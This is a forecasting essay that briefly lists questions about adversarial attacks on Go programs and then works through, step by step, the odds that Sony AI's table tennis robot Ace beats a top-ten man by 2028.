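- **Does the attack need one exact sequence, or does it work in many forms?** Go programs used to misplay a long opening called the flying dagger, and developers fixed this with targeted training. Rings come in far too many forms to cover one by one.
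- **How quickly does extra search help?** If the program gains as much from search against the attacker as in ordinary games, the flaw is probably shallow. Wu describes the gift attack as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which makes it easier for search to correct than a ring.
- **Does each new attack cost more than the last?** Rising costs suggest that the developer is running out of holes to fix. For KataGo, retraining took 1,098 chip-days against the December 2023 network but only 293 against the stronger one from May 2024.
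- **Do programs with a different design have the same flaw?** If they do, replacing one part is unlikely to remove it.
- **What did the repair cost in ordinary strength?** Developers may not keep a defence that makes the program weaker in normal games.
- **May the program change between games?** Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while attackers are still learning to beat it. This could protect it in a real match, but not under a question that requires one fixed version.
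- **Can anyone calculate the most that an opponent could gain?** If so, the forecaster can use that limit and ignore the other questions. If not, the probability of another successful attack should stay well above zero, even after several failed attempts.

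## A forecast worked from start to finish

Will a robot beat a man ranked in the world's top ten at table tennis by the end of 2028, in a best-of-seven match under official rules? The question became serious in 2026, when Sony AI's robot Ace began to beat professionals regularly. The calculation below is illustrative, and several of its inputs are judgements that another forecaster could reasonably change.

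### Checking the news and the wording

Nothing published between June and early December 2026 settles the question. Xinhua's *AI vs. AI* (2026) shows two robots playing each other at a Shanghai trade fair in November and keeping up a rally of 142 shots. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, describes an August tournament in Beijing where humanoid robots from 12 teams also played only each other. A humanoid exchanged shots with the Olympic champion Ding Ning at the opening ceremony, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026), but this was a show rather than a match.

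Sony has published no newer results either. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (Torrente, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) lists Ace's sessions against strong players. The last one is from April, although the paper was revised in late October.

The question is therefore still open, but "official rules" needs more detail. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, explain that Ace's opponents never change ends, for safety. Ace also serves with one hand, which the rules allow at the referee's discretion for players with a disability. And four games in Sony's results ended 11–10, although the international rules require a two-point lead. A better wording is:

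> Will an autonomous robot beat a man in a best-of-seven singles match by 31 December 2028, if he is in the top ten of the official world ranking in the week of the match? International rules apply, including the two-point lead, except that the players need not change ends and the robot may serve with one hand. The robot may use cameras placed around the court. The organisers must announce the match beforehand, and the umpires must be independent of the robot's developer. If no such match takes place, the answer is no.

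A robot needs only one win to meet this standard, so it could do so without being better than the best men, who lose quite often. In October 2026 Sora Matsushima, ranked first in the world, lost 3–1 to the man ranked 19th, and Tomokazu Harimoto, ranked third, lost 3–0 to the man ranked 30th at the same tournament (한, 2026, *‘충격’ 日 탁구 망신살 제대로네…세계랭킹 1위, 3위 줄줄이 탈락*). A month earlier Harimoto had lost to an Iranian ranked 344th, according to the Japanese sports site Qoly.

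### Table tennis robots before Ace

Engineers have built table tennis robots since the 1980s. *Application of Table Tennis Ball Trajectory and Rotation-Oriented Prediction Algorithm* traces the first contest rules to the University of Portsmouth in 1983. The rules specified a table only half a metre wide. In 1987 a camera-guided robot arm at Bell Labs kept up nearly 20 exchanges with a person.

Google DeepMind later built a robot that could play whole games of table tennis against people. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) reports that players told its makers it was weaker against underspin, and that they measured its return rate to check this. Beginners were less able than better players to find such weaknesses. Sony AI (2026) claims that no robot before Ace had played above amateur level in competition.

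### How Ace sees, decides and moves

The ball can travel at more than 20 metres a second, and it often reaches a player less than a quarter of a second after the opponent hits it. Ace has to do three things in that time.

Nine cameras around the court take 200 pictures a second and locate the ball to within about 3 millimetres. Three more cameras, which register only changes in brightness, use moving mirrors to follow the ball and measure its spin. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* reports a delay of 10.2 milliseconds before Ace has this information.

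A neural network controls the robot, Ace, during rallies. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, starting from situations recorded in human play. For each shot, the 2026 version receives one of nine instructions, each combining an aim (left, middle or right) with a spin (topspin, backspin or none). Varying the instruction makes Ace harder to predict. The network can adjust the swing while the ball is in the air.

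A separate program searches for good serves for Ace in simulation. People then test them on the real robot, and the best go into a library of about 20. In a match, Ace replays a serve from the library without correcting the movement, and it picks each serve to have a different spin from the one before.

The arm has six joints and rides on two rails, so it can cover an area 3.6 metres square. Mukai and colleagues measured a racket speed of 22 metres a second, with a full swing every 0.8 seconds. Elite players reach about 20 metres a second in a smash.

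### A year of results

In April 2025 Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, meaning people with more than ten years' experience who trained about 20 hours a week. It lost both matches against professionals, though it took a game from one of them (Walia 2026, *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*). In December 2025 it beat one of two professionals.

Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the scores of 24 best-of-three matches against eight more professionals between February and April 2026.

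| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takako Nagao | 195 (women) | 3 of 3 | No |
| Maki Shiomi | 32 (women) | 5 of 6 | No |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Daito Ono | 296 (men) | 0 of 3 | No |
| Shunsuke Okano | 179 (men) | 2 of 2 | No |
| Tonin Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Fumiya Igarashi | 211 (men) | 1 of 2 | Yes |

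Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women and four of ten against men. Its win rates against the four men were 0%, 100%, 33% and 50%, which do not follow their rankings. Ace lost every game to Ono, whose best ranking is the lowest of the four, but conceded only 13 points in four games to Okano. Playing style may matter a lot, but with only two or three short matches per opponent, the pattern could also be luck.

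Sony attributes the improvement since 2025 mainly to retraining. It doubled the size of the network that controls rallies, trained it on shots from stronger opponents, and rewarded it for moving early to where it would meet the ball. Engineers also made the simulator's physics more accurate, cut more than 4 kilograms from the robot's base, fitted stronger motors to two joints, and reduced the delay in detecting the ball to about 8.5 milliseconds. Ace now hits the ball about as fast as the professionals it played, but it still cannot produce their most extreme spin.

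The record on serve shows the trend in more detail. Ley, Dominicy and Bruneel, in *Mutual Point-winning Probabilities (MPW)*, propose describing a player by the chance of winning a point against a given opponent, as server and as receiver. Torrente and colleagues report both figures for Ace, but each of their entries pools all the sessions up to that date. Subtracting the earlier sessions gives these approximate shares of points won on Ace's own serve:

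| Session | Ace's serves | Points won |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 177 | 48% |
| November 2025 | 102 | 56% |
| December 2025 | 171 | 56% |
| February 2026 | 125 | 55% |
| March 2026 | 109 | 61% |
| April 2026 (Hirano only) | 40 | 65% |

Professional men win about 53% of the points they serve against each other. The last row covers only one opponent and 40 serves, so its 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 78%. The rise over the whole year is still convincing, because the later opponents were mostly stronger than the earlier ones.

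### How good is Ace among men?

Hirano, who won two Olympic silver medals with Japan's team, thought after her defeat that Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men. She found that it made no mistakes in steady rallies, but thought a man with a better serve or more power could break through its defence.

The match results fit a lower rank better, somewhere around 250th. In April 2026 Igarashi, Okano and Ono were ranked 223rd, 193rd and 357th, and Ryuzaki had no current ranking. A man ranked 50th should usually beat such players, but Ace lost six of its ten matches against them. The 95% interval for its win rate is 12% to 74%, however, so Hirano may still be right.

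A forecaster needs ratings to turn ranks into chances of winning. Arpelo's *Sora Matsushima* gives the world number one an Elo rating of 1809, only the sixth-highest among the 70 active men on the site. He has won 51 of the 74 matches the site tracks, and his rating has ranged from 1468 to 1829 since March 2024.

Suppose that a top-ten man is rated about 1800, the man ranked 50th about 1550 and the man ranked 250th about 1350. The last two figures are guesses guided by that range. The Elo formula then gives Ace these chances in a match, depending on how much it improves after April 2026:

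| Ace's level in April 2026 | No gain | 150 points | 300 points | 600 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th among men (250 points behind) | 19% | 36% | 57% | 88% |
| 250th among men (450 points behind) | 7% | 15% | 30% | 70% |

In *Assessing the Convergence of the Elo Ranking Model*, Robbins found in simulations that Elo ratings can rank players correctly after enough matches but still give unreliable win chances. The percentages in the table could easily be off by ten points even if the ranks were right.

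### The calculation

**1. The forecast starts from a base rate.** Ace first won a match against a professional in December 2025, so it has three years until the deadline to beat one of the best. Machines made the same step within a year in Go, Dota 2 and drone racing. In draughts and chess, programs took more than a decade to go from beating masters to beating the best. (The StarCraft II match against Serral is too disputed to count.) Laplace's rule gives (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 57%. The list is biased towards tasks that machines have already mastered, and only drone racing is physical, so 50% is a fairer starting point.

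**The second step is to add the trend.** Ace lost both of its matches against professionals in April 2025, so Laplace's rule puts its chance of winning at 25%. In spring 2026 it won 93% of its matches against women and 40% against men. The 2025 matches were split equally between women and men, and the same split in 2026 would give an average of 66%. Going from 25% to 66% is a gain of about 300 Elo points in a year. Two matches are very weak evidence for the starting value, since a robot with a 60% chance of winning each would lose both 16% of the time.

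Progress may also slow. Sony has already made the easier improvements, and stronger opponents hit shots that Ace has rarely faced in training. We therefore assume that Ace will gain 300 more points by the time of a match in 2028, so it would take about two years to repeat the gain it made in one.

**3. Converting the ranks.** The midpoint of the two estimates of Ace's level put it 350 points behind a top-ten man in April 2026. A gain of 300 points would leave it 50 behind.

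**4. Discount the evidence.** Three problems probably make Ace look stronger than it would be in the match that the question describes.

- *New opponents.* All eight professionals were meeting Ace for the first time. Ratings Central's *How the Rating System Works* explains that its table tennis ratings treat a player's strength as constant during an event, but people facing a robot may learn quickly. Ryuzaki won only five points in his first match against Ace and then won the next two. A longer match gives more time for this. In the final of the 2026 Asian championships, Harimoto met Li Tianyang, a defensive player he had never faced. *张本智和发文庆祝！直言积分会清零奖牌不会，再提巴黎输给樊振东 亚锦赛男单2连冠* (2026) describes how he lost the first game 11–1 and the second as well, got used to Li's spin, and won the next three. Over the best of three he would have lost. On the other side, Shiomi took one match of four from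 Ace in February and neither of two in March. Take off 50 points.
- *Sony's own reporting.* Half the opponents played in internal sessions without outside umpires. Leaving those out makes no difference against men, because Ace won two of the remaining five matches, which is again 40%. Sony also chose the opponents and published the results, and the record has a gap: Mukai and colleagues count eight professionals beaten out of nine, while the published table has seven out of eight. The missing opponent is one whom Ace beat, so there is no sign that Sony hid a defeat. Take off 25 points.
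- *Undiscovered weaknesses.* Nobody outside Sony has had months to practise against Ace, or has trained an opponent to exploit it. A top player who prepared properly might find a serve or a spin that it handles badly. Take off another 25 points.

Ace is now 150 points behind, which gives it a 30% chance in one match.

**5. Combine the two estimates.** The base rate gives 50% and the ratings give 30%. Neither is clearly better, so the forecast starts at the midpoint, 40%. Sony could also try again after a defeat, against the same man or another. Two independent attempts at 40% each would give a 64% chance of at least one win, but a weakness that lost one match would probably lose the next, and there may be no second attempt. The forecast therefore adds only ten percentage points, giving a 50% chance of at least one win if Ace plays a top-ten man at all.

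**6. The match may never happen.** Sony has sought out better and better opponents, and Mukai and colleagues think Ace could beat the world's top-ranked man with its current hardware, though they add that the adaptability of such players may prevent it. These are reasons to expect another challenge. But they also consider the current hardware a good balance, because matches would lose their excitement if robots far outclassed people. Torrente has moved to another organisation, and Sony may feel it has made its point, as DeepMind did with StarCraft.

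Suppose there is a 60% chance that Sony, or a rival that catches up, keeps looking for stronger opponents until the deadline. If that happens, suppose there is a two-in-three chance that a top-ten man agrees to a public match in the required format. The chance of both is then 40%.

The forecast is then

chance of "yes" = 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%

### What moves the forecast most

Each row of this table changes one assumption and keeps the others as they were.

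| Assumption | Low and high values | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a qualifying match takes place | 20% to 70% | 10% to 35% |
| Ace's gain after April 2026 | 0 to 600 points | 15% to 28% |
| Base rate | 30% to 70% | 16% to 24% |
| Ace's level in April 2026 | 250th to 50th | 18% to 23% |
| Total discount | 200 to 0 points | 18% to 23% |

The forecast depends most on the chance of a match, which has little to do with how well Ace plays. A 20% chance of a match and no improvement by Ace would give a forecast of 8%. A 70% chance of a match and a gain of 600 points would give 49%. It would take several errors in the same direction to reach either figure, so a reasonable range is 10% to 35%, with 20% as the best estimate.

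A forecaster who wanted to know only whether a robot *could* beat a top-ten man by the end of 2028 would drop step 6 and say about 50%. Requiring a public result lowers the forecast to 20%.

The steps are also less independent than the arithmetic implies. Sony would be more willing to arrange a match if private tests had gone well, so a match that took place would probably involve a better robot than the average one assumed here, which raises the forecast a little. But a top player with a reputation to protect might accept only after watching Ace struggle against lower-ranked men, which would lower the forecast.

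The match to watch for is a best-of-seven against a man in the world's top 50, with outside umpires. A win would support Hirano's estimate of Ace's level and show that Sony was still looking for stronger opponents. The forecast would then be about 34%, with Ace placed at 50th in April 2026 and the chance of a qualifying match raised to 60%. A heavy defeat would support the lower estimate and might discourage Sony from going further. The forecast would then fall to about 11%, with Ace placed at 250th and the chance of a match at 25%. If Sony set a date for a match against a top-ten man, the announcement alone should raise the forecast to nearly 50%.
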